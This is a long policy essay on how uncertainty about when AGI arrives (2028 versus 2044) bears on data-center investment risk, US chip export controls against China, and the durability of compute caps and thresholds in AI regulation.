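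Recent press figures for the revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic often rest on unnamed sources. The accounts of listed companies are more reliable, and they show strong growth. Google Cloud's third-quarter revenue rose 103 per cent in a year to $30.7 billion, and its operating profit tripled to $11.1 billion, according to *GOOGL Stock Slumps 11% After-Hours* (Asianet Newsable, 2026). Amazon's cloud revenue grew 39 per cent to $46 billion. *Why Big Tech earnings are a crucial report card* (Chittum, 2026) reported that Microsoft's grew 48 per cent and that its finance chief said demand still exceeded supply. These totals include plenty of ordinary computing as well as AI.

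Alphabet expects to spend about $200 billion this year. If the split matches the third quarter's, $130 billion of that will go to equipment with a six-year life, or nearly $22 billion a year spread over that life. Assuming that what the other $70 billion buys lasts an average of 20 years, the total cost is roughly $25 billion a year before electricity, staff or any return to investors. Google Cloud's operating profit is running about $30 billion a year higher than it was a year ago, even after the cost of equipment already in service. Existing customers could therefore plausibly pay for this year's construction if they kept spending at today's rate.

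They could not pay for many more years like it. If Alphabet spent $200 billion every year until 2032, servers and networking equipment alone would cost it $130 billion a year, more than Google Cloud's current annualized revenue. Alphabet plans to spend significantly more in 2027, so it needs demand to keep growing quickly. Some of the recent growth is also less secure than it looks, because it comes from sales of Google's own AI chips and from AI start-ups whose investors may lose interest if AGI looks 18 years away.

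Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, conceded that it "might be more convenient" to spread the spending over 25 years, but said the opportunity did not allow it. He is right about today's cloud customers, who would go elsewhere if Amazon built more slowly. If AGI arrives in 2044, however, companies would have most of those 25 years to build for it.

### Who bears the loss

Shareholders have already taken some losses. Amazon, Alphabet and Meta all spent more cash than they brought in during the third quarter. Alphabet's shares fell almost 13 per cent in a day, cutting its value by $500 billion, even though its cloud revenue had doubled. Four technology giants together lost nearly $900 billion in market value after reporting their results, according to Financial Times figures cited in Finance.ua's *Техногиганты потеряли $900 млрд капитализации из-за ИИ*. Alphabet also couldn't simply stop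 spending if AGI were delayed. Rijo (2026), in *Google ad clicks gain 8% in Q3*, reported that the company has $1.08 trillion of commitments that run past 2031.

Lenders carry a growing share of the risk. Amazon, Alphabet, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle issued $218 billion of investment-grade bonds in the first nine months of 2026. These companies have other income and would probably repay, but some of the risk falls on other investors. Meta owns only 20 per cent of two data center projects in Louisiana and Texas, which together should cost $41 billion, and will start paying rent on them in 2028 and 2029. Outside investors are supplying the remaining $33 billion or so, and if Meta left, they would need another tenant for two enormous, specialised buildings.

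Households could lose money without having invested any. A utility that builds a power line for a data center usually recovers the cost from customers over several decades. Suppose the line costs $1 billion, repaid evenly over 40 years, and the data center closes after 10. Other customers then owe $750 million, plus interest, for a line they may not need. The IEA has found no consistent link so far between data centers and higher electricity prices, and a large, steady customer can even lower bills where the grid has spare capacity. The IEA is concerned about places where utilities must build a lot for customers whose plans may change.

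Regulators can reduce this risk by making data centers pay for grid upgrades in advance and sign long contracts with minimum bills. Texas is moving that way, according to Mondaq's *Texas Governor Directs A Halt On Data Center Permitting* (2026). A 10-year contract would protect households if AGI came in 2028, but it would be too short for a 2044 arrival because it would expire in the 2030s.

Taxpayers lose when local governments give up revenue for benefits that do not last. Kern (2026) wrote in *Texas’ First Data-Center Permit After The Freeze Went To SpaceX’s $24B Starbase* that Oracle representatives promised 1,000 long-term jobs at the Stargate campus in Abilene, Texas, and about $30 million a year for the city after a tax break. The Texas Tribune estimated that the site would employ roughly 100 workers once it is running. The city took in 34 per cent more sales tax through May than a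 year earlier, but rents have risen nearly 50 per cent.

### The fiber-optic boom

American telecoms companies made a similar bet after Congress opened the industry to more competition in 1996. Over the next five years, they put more than $500 billion, most of it borrowed, into fiber-optic cable, switches and wireless networks. Many executives believed that internet traffic was doubling every 100 days, which would multiply it nearly 2,000 times in three years. Kerry Coffman and Andrew Odlyzko, two researchers at AT&T, measured it and found that it was doubling roughly once a year, which would multiply it only eight times over the same period.

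Demand grew very fast by normal standards, but many of the builders still failed. Industry estimates from 2001 suggested that companies were using 5 per cent or less of the new long-distance fiber, and as much as 85 per cent may still have been idle in 2005. Telecoms shares lost about $2 trillion. WorldCom filed for bankruptcy in 2002 with more than $100 billion in assets, a US record at the time. Global Crossing, once worth nearly $50 billion, failed the same year, and a Singaporean company later bought 61.5 per cent of it for $250 million. Equipment makers such as Lucent and Nortel lost money they had lent to their customers. Nvidia, AMD and Broadcom are now backing Meta's plan to issue $95 billion of securities, which could expose the chipmakers to similar losses.

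The fiber eventually came into use. Bandwidth prices fell by more than 90 per cent, which helped make online video cheap, and companies including Google bought unused lines at a discount. Much of the original cost had gone on digging trenches, which nobody had to dig again. The fiber lasts for decades and costs little to keep while idle. Owners could also multiply a cable's capacity by installing better lasers and receivers at its ends.

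Nobody can upgrade a chip the way they can upgrade fiber. If the fiber laid in 2000 had lasted only six years, it would have failed just as online video was taking off in 2006. Someone who bought three-year-old AI chips from a bankrupt company in 2030 would get them at a bargain price, but the chips would have perhaps three years of use left. Power plants and grid connections last longer, more like fiber. An AGI developer in 2044 might find them useful, but their original investors might not benefit, just as Global Crossing's did not.

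### The Texas pause

Politics limited the buildout even in Texas, which has land, wind and cheap gas. On 3 August 2026, Governor Greg Abbott halted grid approvals for data centers until the state had audited the projects (Cobler 2026, *Texas data center projects must stop until state audits them*). The order delayed the first batch review by ERCOT, which runs most of the Texas grid (Walton 2026, *Facing an estimated 474 GW of interconnection requests, Texas hits pause*). On 21 September, Abbott also stopped state permits for the projects.

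ERCOT's queue of 474 gigawatts is more than five times the highest demand its grid has ever met. Much of it is speculative. Thomas Gleeson, the state's chief utility regulator, said in June that "a lot of that load will not actually come here", and a 2025 law makes applicants disclose duplicate requests elsewhere in Texas. A government that built power plants for the whole queue would be repeating the telecoms companies' mistake.

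By late November the pause had partly ended. The state's environmental agency resumed normal permit reviews on 16 November and appears to have issued its first data center permit since then to a $24 billion SpaceX project. But the grid audit isn't finished. ERCOT's reports are due on 10 December, and regulators plan to discuss them on 17 December. The incoming governor, Gina Hinojosa, has promised another pause after she takes office on 19 January.

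If regulators lifted the grid pause on 17 December, it would have lasted about four and a half months. That would be nearly a fifth of a 2-year wait for AGI but only 2 per cent of an 18-year one. With 18 years to wait, a state has time to find out which projects are real and who will pay for them. Local consent also matters more, because residents may live beside these sites for decades. They have little say at present. Collins noted in *Abbott puts the brakes on data center permits* that Texas counties generally cannot zone land as cities can. Caldwell County, where one planned campus would exceed 4 gigawatts, therefore depends on the state to set limits.

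### Spending on the slow parts first

A government unsure when AGI will arrive could start the slow, long-lived projects now and leave buying chips to companies that have customers for them. Transmission lines and substations can also serve factories, electric cars and home heating if AI needs less power than expected. Officials could approve sites and plan their grid connections years before anyone installs servers. They could still build too much, as some public energy programmes did when planners expected scarcity too soon, but the surplus would keep some value.

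Public subsidies for data centers and power plants would do little to prepare for AGI arriving in 2028. Private money already covers that case, as the National Center for Energy Analytics' *The Rise of AI* points out, and a subsidy would add little to its $730 billion a year. Subsidising chips would also be a mistake if governments had halted AI development, because a large stock of unused compute would make any breach of the halt more dangerous. Public money can do more for transmission lines that take 10 or 15 years to plan and build, because few private investors will wait that long for a return.

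## Export controls on AI chips

Besides building up its own compute, a government can try to limit a rival's through export controls, which stop companies from selling certain goods to named countries. Since October 2022, the United States has used them to keep advanced AI chips, and the equipment to make them, out of China. If transformative AI arrived at the end of 2028, China would have fewer and weaker chips than it would have had without the controls. If it arrived at the end of 2044, China would have had 22 years, and a strong reason, to replace the chips and equipment it could not buy.

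### What the controls cover and how soon they matter

The best-known controls apply to finished AI chips, such as the Nvidia processors used in most data centers. Others apply to high-bandwidth memory, which sits beside the processor and supplies data fast enough to keep it busy, and to the design software that turns a circuit into a pattern a factory can print. The rest apply to chipmaking machines, especially lithography scanners, which use light to print circuits on silicon. Extreme-ultraviolet (EUV) scanners, which only the Dutch company ASML sells, print much finer patterns than the older deep-ultraviolet (DUV) scanners.

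In 2025 Erich Grunewald, who researches chip controls, and David Manheim, who works on AI policy, publicly debated how long export controls on AI chips take to have an effect. Grunewald reasoned that a company needs 6 to 12 months to obtain and install chips and another 6 to 18 months to train a model on them, so a ban affects new models after about one to two years and the running of existing models sooner.

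Export controls on chipmaking machines take longer to have an effect than controls on chips. China lost access to EUV scanners in 2019, and Grunewald thought the effect on SMIC, China's biggest chipmaker, was apparent by 2023. He expected machine controls imposed in 2025 to reduce chip production in the late 2020s and to affect AI systems around 2030.

| Controlled item | Delay before AI systems change | First effect of a control imposed at the end of 2026 |
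|---|---|---|
| Finished AI chips | 1 to 2 years | End of 2027 to end of 2028 |
| High-bandwidth memory, design software | Between chips and machines | Roughly 2028 to 2031 |
| Chipmaking machines | About 5 years | About 2031 |

By these estimates, a new export control on chipmaking machines would barely help a government that expects transformative AI at the end of 2028. Manheim argued that forecasters with medians around 2029 or 2030 expect the decisive events to be under way by the time such a control has any effect. These controls make the most sense for someone who expects transformative AI in the 2030s.

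### US policy at the end of 2026

The early American rules on chipmaking machines aimed to keep China's processor factories at about the 16/14-nanometre generation, according to Lawfare (smaller numbers mean newer technology). The rules failed almost immediately. SMIC produced 7-nanometre chips in 2022, according to CSIS's *Securing the AGI Laurel*, by using deep-ultraviolet (DUV) machines to print each complex pattern as a series of simpler ones.

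Officials then tightened the rules every year until December 2024. President Trump's administration was less keen to restrict sales. In late 2025 it allowed Nvidia to sell China the H200, a chip one generation behind the best, in return for 25 per cent of the revenue, according to The Business Times' *Nvidia’s scandal gives US Congress the mandate to lock in export controls*. The Commerce Department approved exports of 879,868 advanced chips to Chinese companies between December 2025 and May 2026, according to congressional records reported in Radar Online's *Republican Congressman Sounds Alarm Over Trump's Nvidia Chip Sales* (2026). Far fewer H200s seem to have reached China, and Nvidia has since stopped selling them there.

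Attitudes in Washington changed in November 2026 during a scandal over Nvidia chips that had reached China through an intermediary. The Commerce Department issued a rule that begins to stop Chinese firms from renting large clusters of chips abroad. Maggie Eastland reported in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* that by early December congressional leaders had agreed to attach three bills to the annual defence bill, which has passed every year for half a century. None of the three had become law by then.

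The AI Overwatch Act would ban sales of Nvidia's Blackwell chips and equally capable chips to China for at least 18 months. The Chip Security Act would require exporters to track where advanced chips go. The MATCH Act, as introduced in April, would ban sales of immersion DUV scanners, the most capable type of DUV chipmaking machine, to anyone in China and would restrict five named companies, including SMIC and Huawei, according to Tom's Hardware's *Congress moves to strip the DoC of chip-export discretion*. If the Netherlands and Japan did not adopt matching rules in time, the United States would apply its own rules to their companies.

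The main gap the MATCH Act's sponsors want to close is in the controls on servicing. Scanners need constant maintenance. American toolmakers may not service machines in advanced Chinese factories, but ASML and Japan's Tokyo Electron still can, as ChinaTalk's *Will the MATCH Act Change Chip Controls?* explains. Negotiators have softened the bill so that foreign firms would need American permission to service restricted machines, rather than being banned from doing so.

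### The argument that the controls backfire

Toby Ord argues in *Broad Timelines* that by 2035 the controls "may well have backfired", because they gave China an incentive to build its own chip industry and 13 years to get good at it. According to Ord, the White House considered this danger when it drafted the rules but was focused on shorter timelines. He adds that China may have invaded Taiwan by then, which would cut the West off from its biggest source of chips. In that case the United States could lose its lead even if Chinese factories had not caught up.

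Manheim argued more broadly that if AI takes off before about 2028, it is too late for new factories to change who has the chips. If it develops gradually, the winners will be the countries that use AI best, regardless of who makes the hardware. He also doubted that a ban could hold for long. Chips are worth most where someone can earn most from them, so buyers will pay smugglers and middlemen to get them, and a ban works like a tax.

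He also argued that a Chinese chip only a quarter as efficient as its rivals can still compete at running models if electricity costs less than a quarter as much. But this leaves out the price of the chips. A data center that needs four times as many must buy, house and connect them all, however cheap its power is.

### The replies, and what Manheim conceded

China wanted its own chip industry long before the export controls of 2022. Its main lithography company, SMEE, dates from the early 2000s. The government set up a national chip investment fund in 2014 and made chips a priority of its "Made in China 2025" plan the following year. The controls may have changed how Chinese companies responded to this ambition. A chipmaker that could buy from ASML had little reason to risk production on a machine from SMEE. Chipmakers that could no longer buy from ASML became customers for SMEE and its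 domestic rivals.

Grunewald's main reply was that lithography is exceptionally hard to copy. He pointed out in 2025 that after 23 years SMEE still had essentially no market share and had not produced an immersion DUV machine, let alone an EUV one. He thought China would certainly make decent AI chips, but that they would cost more, perform worse and be fewer in number than those from Taiwan's TSMC. He also thought repeated DUV printing would probably hit a hard limit around the generations called 2 or 1.4 nanometres. He expected China to lack EUV machines for at least another five years and plausibly well into the 2030s. He concluded that today's controls could substantially affect access to compute well into the 2030s or even the 2040s.

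A second critic, who works on chip export policy, argued that Manheim had treated controls as all or nothing. Russia still sells its oil despite sanctions, but in 2024 and 2025 it had to accept $15 to $20 a barrel less than the international price. A leaky chip ban could do similar damage. With ten times China's compute, the United States could run ten times as many AI agents even if the two countries' models were equally good. A lead of two or three years might also help American firms design better chips and so extend the lead. But the critic agreed that China could catch up significantly after 2035.

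CSIS argues, contrary to Ord, that the controls become more effective over time. Training GPT-4 took about 25,000 chips, and by 2030 a single frontier model may need millions. China can assemble a cluster of 100,000 by pooling legal imports, smuggled chips and its own production, but it may not be able to assemble millions this way. The argument depends on training runs continuing to grow. If transformative AI comes late because larger models stopped yielding better results, a rival with fewer chips may not be at much of a disadvantage.

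Manheim accepted Grunewald's lag estimates and said that Grunewald knew more about chip manufacturing than he did. He had assumed that a Chinese company could rent compute almost as well as own it, but he changed his mind substantially after Grunewald set out the obstacles: leading developers want exclusive control of their clusters, Chinese privacy law complicates the use of foreign data centers, and the United States could cut off most of the world's rentable compute. Other arguments had persuaded him that it matters where a chip is made, since a buyer cannot reliably check one for hidden backdoors. He concluded that chip export controls probably would make a difference, but he remained doubtful about subsidies for domestic factories.

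His concessions mostly concern the next decade. He still expected investment to raise China's production far above the West's if takeoff came after 2035, and he worried that fights over hardware would damage the cooperation needed to keep AI under control. Grunewald thought he was too optimistic about Chinese manufacturing. They still disagree about arrival in 2044 because they differ on how fast China can learn to make the machines.

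### Chinese chips since 2025

Nvidia shipped 678,000 AI chips in China in the first half of 2026, 44 per cent fewer than a year earlier, according to a report by the research firm IDC covered in The Standard's *Nvidia's China AI-chip share falls as Huawei closes gap, report finds*. Huawei shipped 572,000, up from just over 300,000. Based on IDC's growth rates, the whole market grew from about 1.9 million chips to 2 million, so Chinese suppliers more than made up for the fall in Nvidia's shipments in number.

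The Chinese chips were not as good as the foreign ones they replaced. IDC counts units, and much of the growth was in chips built for narrower tasks, such as running trained models. Huawei's Eric Xu claims that the company's Ascend chips now outsell Nvidia's in China, but he concedes that they are less powerful and that Huawei cannot meet demand even there, according to ServerNews' *Глава Huawei*.

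Manufacturing problems explain part of the shortage. When SMIC uses DUV machines to make advanced chips, only about 40 per cent of the chips on a wafer work, compared with the usual 80 per cent, according to industry insiders cited in Hindustan Times' *Not all America’s new chip curbs on China are well-advised*. SMIC so needs about twice as many wafers to produce the same number of working chips. David Dai, an analyst at the broker Bernstein, thinks Chinese firms cannot shrink their circuits any further with the tools they have.

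CSIS projected that the United States would have 14.3 million AI chips at the end of 2025 and China 4.6 million, not counting smuggled ones. The gap in computing power was wider because American chips are better. Chinese models have done better than the chip gap would lead one to expect. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, estimated in early 2026 that the best Chinese models had trailed the best American ones by an average of seven months since 2023. That lag may have grown during this year's faster progress. Even so, a country can stay within a year of the frontier with much less compute, partly by learning from methods others publish. The shortage may limit how many copies of a model China can run more than it limits the quality of its best model.

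### Progress on the machines

China has moved faster on DUV than Grunewald's description of SMEE suggested. *China's first home-grown immersion DUV production reveals real test beyond prototypes* (Li, 2026) reports that in July China began producing its own immersion DUV scanners for limited commercial use. This came about a year after Grunewald pointed out that SMEE had failed to take that step in 23 years. Reliable production in volume is still much harder than building a few machines.

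The start-up Langdao Silex exhibited a prototype EUV light source in Shanghai this autumn but did not switch it on. The company claims an output of 15 watts and needs another three to five years to bring the technology to market, according to Tom's Hardware's *China startup demoes prototype EUV light source*. A working scanner also needs extremely precise mirrors and a stage that moves the wafer without error. China has publicised a wider EUV breakthrough, but Jo (2026) treated it with caution in *China talks up EUV progress, but gap with ASML remains wide*.

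ASML's history gives a rough idea of how long the rest might take. Its early demonstration machines had light sources of about 10 watts in 2007, and later test machines reached 11 watts in 2012. Chipmakers began high-volume production with EUV around 2019. If Langdao is now where ASML was in 2007 or 2012, the same pace would give China usable machines between 2033 and 2038. The comparison overstates Langdao's progress, because Langdao seems to measure its power at a more favourable point. China also lacks ASML's network of specialist suppliers, but it already knows that the method works. Even if the machines arrived several years after 2038, China would have its own EUV machines by the end of 2044.

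China may not need EUV machines. According to CSIS, engineers in the 1980s thought ordinary optical lithography was near its limit, and IBM and Bell Labs invested heavily in X-ray lithography instead. Optical methods then improved for decades. China has more reason than anyone to look for a technology to replace EUV, and one that did so by the 2040s could make ASML's monopoly much less valuable.

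### Whether the controls caused the catch-up

Bernstein estimates that Chinese toolmakers' share of their home market has grown from under a tenth in 2021 to over a quarter this year. The timing fits the argument that export controls backfire, but state subsidies were rising too, and nobody knows what the share would have been without the controls.

Threats of new controls have also led Chinese factories to hoard chipmaking equipment. China accounted for about 15 per cent of ASML's equipment sales in 2022 and 40 per cent in 2024. By one estimate, Chinese factories own 340 or more DUV machines, over twice as many as they had when 2024 began. They can buy more while Congress considers the MATCH Act, which has been before it since April, and the Act's deadline for allied countries would give them another five to eight months.

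The sale of Nvidia's H200 chips to China is the best available test of whether selling chips reduces China's drive to make its own. Beijing made companies seek approval to import Nvidia chips that the United States allowed, although the offer of better chips should have slowed the switch to Huawei if export controls were the only motive for it. ServerNews traces Beijing's resistance to 2025, when Washington blocked the H20, a weaker chip, and Chinese officials began urging companies to buy local ones. When Nvidia began shipping H200s, they brought in less than 1 per cent of its data center revenue. Xu's explanation was that Chinese chips may be slower, but nobody abroad can cut off the supply.

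This supports Ord's account of how the controls affected Chinese policy, but it also weakens the case for lifting them now. China has already decided that it cannot rely on American chips, and a few years of easy sales would probably not reverse that decision. A government choosing its policy in 2026 should therefore worry less about giving China a reason to replace American chips than about giving Chinese toolmakers more customers.

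Smuggling weakens the chip ban. On 1 December Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, conceded under oath that some of its chips had been diverted to China, though he said Nvidia had obeyed the law. There is no reliable count of the diverted chips. The agency that enforces the rules has too few experts. Chinese firms have also been able to rent Nvidia chips legally in Malaysia and Singapore.

### A tenfold lead in 2028 and 2044

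Suppose the United States has ten times China's compute at the end of 2026, and that the ratio halves every three years. After *t* years the ratio is 10 × 2^(−*t*/3). At the end of 2028 the United States has 6.3 times as much compute as China. The two countries have equal compute at about the end of 2036. By the end of 2044 the ratio has halved six times, to 10/64, so China has 6.4 times as much compute as the United States.

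| Ratio halves every | End of 2028 | The two are equal | End of 2044 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 years | US ahead 6.3 to 1 | End of 2036 | China ahead 6.4 to 1 |
| 6 years | US ahead 7.9 to 1 | End of 2046 | US ahead 1.25 to 1 |
| 10 years | US ahead 8.7 to 1 | Early 2060 | US ahead 2.9 to 1 |

How fast China catches up barely affects the result for 2028 but determines the result for 2044. The size of the initial US lead matters much less over the longer period. Doubling that lead to twenty times China's compute would delay parity by only three years if the ratio still halved every three years.

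A three-year halving period is a strong assumption, because it requires China's compute to grow about 26 per cent a year faster than America's for 18 years, including the eight years after China catches up. China's growth might slow once it reached parity, since its companies would no longer be copying a known design. Forethought's view that either country could lead by 2045 is more consistent with a ratio near one than with a huge Chinese advantage.

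The same arithmetic can represent a backfire, in which controls shorten the halving period by enough to cancel the larger initial lead. Suppose that without controls the American lead would be only 4 to 1 but would halve every six years, because China would feel less urgency. The United States would be ahead 3.2 to 1 at the end of 2028, and China would be ahead 2 to 1 at the end of 2044. Compared with that baseline, controls that produced the top row of the table would double the American lead in 2028 and more than triple the Chinese lead in 2044. These numbers are invented, and with different halving periods the controls would help at both dates.

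### Which controls to keep

The case for banning sales of finished chips depends most on advanced AI arriving early. A chip that Nvidia doesn't sell to China in 2027 would be scrap long before 2044, but the money and experience that Huawei gains by filling the order would last. The AI Overwatch Act's 18-month minimum is sensible for this reason. A ban that began this month could run out in mid-2028, and Congress could then extend it if transformative AI looked close or let it lapse if not. Limits on renting chips abroad are similar, and a cloud company can cut off a customer much faster than a factory can change its production.

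The ban on selling EUV machines to China is the export control most worth keeping, whenever advanced AI arrives. It has been in place since 2019, so China has already decided how to respond, and the machines are harder to replace than anything else under export control. The ban should still limit Chinese chipmaking in the early 2030s, and perhaps for longer. It may well no longer matter by 2044, but lifting it today would give up several years of advantage for little in return.

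A ban on nearly all remaining DUV machines is much harder to defend. It would affect AI too late for 2028, and it would push Chinese factories towards domestic scanners just as those enter production. China makes about two-thirds of the world's 28-nanometre chips, which go into cars and household electronics, and it could not expand that output without more DUV machines. ASML would lose part of its Chinese business, which brings in about a fifth of its revenue and helps pay for the research that keeps it ahead.

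The MATCH Act would also be hard to undo because, as ChinaTalk notes, no president could unilaterally relax controls written into law. This would keep a president from trading the controls away in a negotiation, which is an advantage if transformative AI is close. But over 18 years, the law could leave the United States restricting exports of machines that China already makes for itself. An expiry date, or a vote every few years, would reduce that risk.

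The MATCH Act's sponsors also make a case that doesn't depend on transformative AI. In Broadband Breakfast's *Bipartisan Bill Targets China’s Access to U.S. Semiconductor Technology* (2026), Representative Bill Huizenga says that China uses American and allied equipment to modernise its military. AI well short of transformative can analyse intelligence, guide drones and find weaknesses in computer networks, so this argument would be as strong in 2035 as it is today. But it supports narrow measures better than broad ones. An army needs far fewer chips than a company training a frontier model, and a modest amount of smuggling could supply it. Restrictions on military buyers and their suppliers, with enough inspectors to enforce them, address that problem more directly than a ban on machines that make chips for cars.

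Chip tracking could stay useful for longer than the export bans it is meant to enforce. On 30 November Nvidia said it would require smaller cloud companies outside the United States to use software that can report the location of Nvidia processors. An industry group it belongs to had earlier called such tracking untested and possibly infeasible. If governments later agreed to hold AI back, they would need to know where the large clusters were. China would be more likely to accept tracking if the United States were not using it only to keep chips from China. Once China had as much compute as the United States, Washington would also need to know where Chinese clusters were.

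## Compute caps and compute thresholds

Compute caps and thresholds apply to every developer and depend on how much compute goes into a single model. A cap bans training a model with more than a set number of FLOP. A threshold allows the training but imposes duties on anyone who crosses it, such as testing the model or reporting accidents. Compute appeals to lawmakers because a developer can estimate it before training starts. But the amount needed for a given capability changes every year, which is a much bigger problem for a law that has to work until 2044 than for one that has to work until 2028.

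### The limits in force and on paper

The main limits in force are thresholds. Under the central one in the EU AI Act, regulators presume that a general-purpose model has high-impact capabilities, and so poses a systemic risk, if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP (European Commission, *Article 51*). A developer can contest this by showing that the model is not that capable (Technology's Legal Edge, *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models*, 2025). A lower threshold helps decide which models count as general-purpose. The Commission first suggested 10^22 FLOP and settled on 10^23 (Orrick, *EU Commission*, 2025).

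California, New York and Illinois set their threshold at 10^26 operations, according to Mondaq's *Illinois Imposes Transparency And Safety Obligations On Frontier AI Systems*. Only a handful of models exceeded it in mid-2026, but analysts expected about 30 by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030.

Anthropic (2026) proposed a federal threshold of 10^25 FLOPs that would apply only to companies with over $500 million a year in AI revenue or over $1 billion in AI research spending. David Sacks, a former AI adviser to President Trump, objected on 30 November that a 10^25 threshold would burden smaller developers. He said leading models use about 10^27 FLOPs, a hundred times more, according to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026). His objection is weak against Anthropic's proposal, which exempts small companies.

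Proposed caps vary widely. In the appendixes to *Keep the Future Human*, Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, sketches a cap of 10^27 FLOP for training and 10^20 FLOP per second for running a model. If Sacks is right, the leading companies have already reached that training cap. *A Narrow Path*, a 2024 plan by Andrea Miotti and colleagues, also relies on compute limits and aims to prevent superintelligence for 20 years. The treaty drafted by Scher and colleagues combines a much lower cap with limits on research.

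| Rule | Type | Limit |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Threshold | 10^25 FLOP for systemic risk |
| California, New York and Illinois laws | Threshold | 10^26 FLOP |
| Anthropic's federal proposal | Threshold | 10^25 FLOP, large companies only |
| Keep the Future Human | Cap | 10^27 FLOP, with registration above 10^25 |
| Scher and colleagues' treaty | Cap | 10^24 FLOP, with monitoring above 10^22 |

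### Eighteen years of better algorithms

If the compute needed for a capability falls by a factor *g* each year, a capability that takes 10^26 FLOP today will take 10^26/*g*^*t* after *t* years.

| Yearly improvement | Needed at the end of 2028 | Needed at the end of 2044 |
|---|---|---|
| 1.8-fold | 3.1 × 10^25 | 2.5 × 10^21 |
| Threefold | 1.1 × 10^25 | 2.6 × 10^17 |
| Sixfold | 2.8 × 10^24 | About 10^12 |

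A good phone can perform more than 10^12 operations in a second. By a common rule of thumb for splitting compute between model size and training data, 10^12 FLOP would train a model with about 90,000 parameters (the adjustable numbers inside it) on roughly a dozen novels. It is very hard to believe that such a small model could match today's best. Even the threefold rate implies a model with about 46 million parameters, a thirtieth the size of OpenAI's GPT-2 from 2019.

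These rates therefore can't simply continue for 18 years. *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* (Ruiloba Portilla, 2026) cites research by Huang and colleagues that found a minimum size below which a model cannot learn rare, complex tasks, however much data it gets. Nobody knows where the minimum lies for dangerous capabilities. But if the compute needed for a capability stopped falling at 10^20 FLOP, it would still be far below every limit in the first table.

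The estimates vary widely. Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance in language models had halved about every eight months, a nearly threefold reduction each year. Its 95 per cent confidence interval ran from 5 to 14 months, or from a 5.3-fold to a 1.8-fold reduction each year. If those two rates continued for 18 years, the total reductions would differ by a factor of more than 200 million.

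The estimates disagree partly because some improvements help only large models. *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) gives a hypothetical example in which a new design is 1.1 times as efficient as the old one at 10^20 FLOP but four times as efficient at 10^25. Researchers who measured it in small experiments would report much slower progress than a company training large models. Estimates also depend on the task, and on whether they include the later training that teaches a model to reason. Ruiloba Portilla reports that on some mathematics and science tests, this later training improved results as much as a tenfold increase in training compute would.

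Davidson's point suggests that a cap could stay effective for longer than the headline rates imply, because improvements that work only above the cap would not help anyone training below it. But companies that could not build bigger models would have a strong reason to put their best researchers on efficiency.

Caps and thresholds fail in different ways. Suppose training transformative AI with 2026 methods would take 10^35 FLOP, far more than anyone could afford. If methods became three times as efficient each year, it would take 2.6 × 10^26 FLOP by the end of 2044. Aguirre's cap, if unchanged, would allow that training run. The 10^26 threshold in the state laws would still cover the model, but by then it would probably also cover a vast number of harmless ones, and regulators would have to pick it out from among them.

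### Cheaper chips and smaller copies

Cheaper hardware adds to the problem. Heffernan's *The 2030 Compute Landscape* cites an Epoch figure that AI chip performance per dollar has risen about 49 per cent a year since 2023. At that rate, a 10^26 training run that costs $100 million today (an illustrative figure) would cost about $45 million at the end of 2028 and $76,000 at the end of 2044, even without better algorithms. A limit that now affects a few rich companies would by then affect anyone who could afford a new car.

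Developers can also split a training run between sites. This leaves the total compute unchanged, so the law still applies, but inspectors have no single large data center to look for. Google DeepMind researchers showed in 2023 that groups of chips could train a model together while communicating 500 times less often than usual. A year later, the start-up Prime Intellect trained a model with 10 billion parameters on computers across three continents. That run used only about 6 × 10^22 FLOP, so it doesn't show that the method works at the frontier, but developers will have 18 years to improve it if transformative AI comes late.

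Another difficulty is distillation, in which a developer trains a small model on the outputs of a large one. Technology's Legal Edge explains that under the EU guidelines, a smaller version of a general-purpose model still counts as general-purpose. Aguirre would add the large model's training compute to the small model's total. He would trace AI-made inputs back until he reached one that a person had changed significantly.

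That works as long as developers have good records. By 2044, most large collections of text will probably contain writing from many generations of AI models, and few developers will know how much compute went into it. A regulator who enforced the rule strictly could find almost every new model in breach of the cap, and one who wanted to avoid that would have to ignore the rule.

### Compute used after training

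A developer can also improve a finished model's answers by letting it work for longer on each task. Ord (2025) suggested in *Inference Scaling and AI Governance* that a model trained with 10^24 FLOP might perform like one trained with 10^27 if it used 10,000 times as much compute to answer. No American state law would cover the model trained with 10^24 FLOP.

Ruiloba Portilla checked this against public test results. To reach the same score on a set of difficult science questions, models trained with about 10^24 FLOP needed 1.6 million tokens, or fragments of text, while those trained with about 10^25 needed 111,000. Those counts differ by a factor of 14, although the post gives the gap as 1.4 orders of magnitude, which would be a factor of 25. A thousandfold cut in training compute is three tenfold cuts, so the inference needed would rise by about 3,000 times using the first factor and 16,000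 times using the second. Ord's figure of 10,000 is therefore a reasonable guess at the increase.

It is less clear whether a developer can get that much improvement. In every period Ruiloba Portilla studied, scores stopped rising once models had used a certain number of tokens, and models with more training compute did better with the same number of tokens. This weakens Ord's example for now. But the evidence comes mostly from science and mathematics tests, the training compute figures for closed models are estimates, and the number of tokens at which scores stop rising has been increasing on most of the tests.

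Ord's second concern would have more time to develop if transformative AI came late. A developer could run a model for a long time to get better answers, train a new model to give those answers quickly, and repeat the cycle. DeepMind used this method for AlphaGo Zero, which started with no knowledge of Go and within 36 hours surpassed the program that had beaten the champion Lee Sedol. Ord thought it unclear whether the method would work for language models. He also noted that although the compute in such a cycle counts as training under the EU Act, oversight begins only when the company puts the model on the European market.

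### Lowering the limit over time

The obvious fix is to lower the cap as algorithms improve. Aguirre would let an international agency lower it, or raise it if the agency judged that safe. The table shows a cap that starts at 10^27 operations and falls by a factor of three each year, along with how long a single chip would take to reach it. The chip performs 10^15 operations a second, roughly the speed of an Nvidia H100 from 2022.

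| Date | Cap | Time for one chip to reach it |
|---|---|---|
| End of 2026 | 10^27 FLOP | 32,000 years |
| End of 2028 | 1.1 × 10^26 FLOP | 3,500 years |
| End of 2035 | 5.1 × 10^22 FLOP | 19 months |
| End of 2044 | 2.6 × 10^18 FLOP | 43 minutes |

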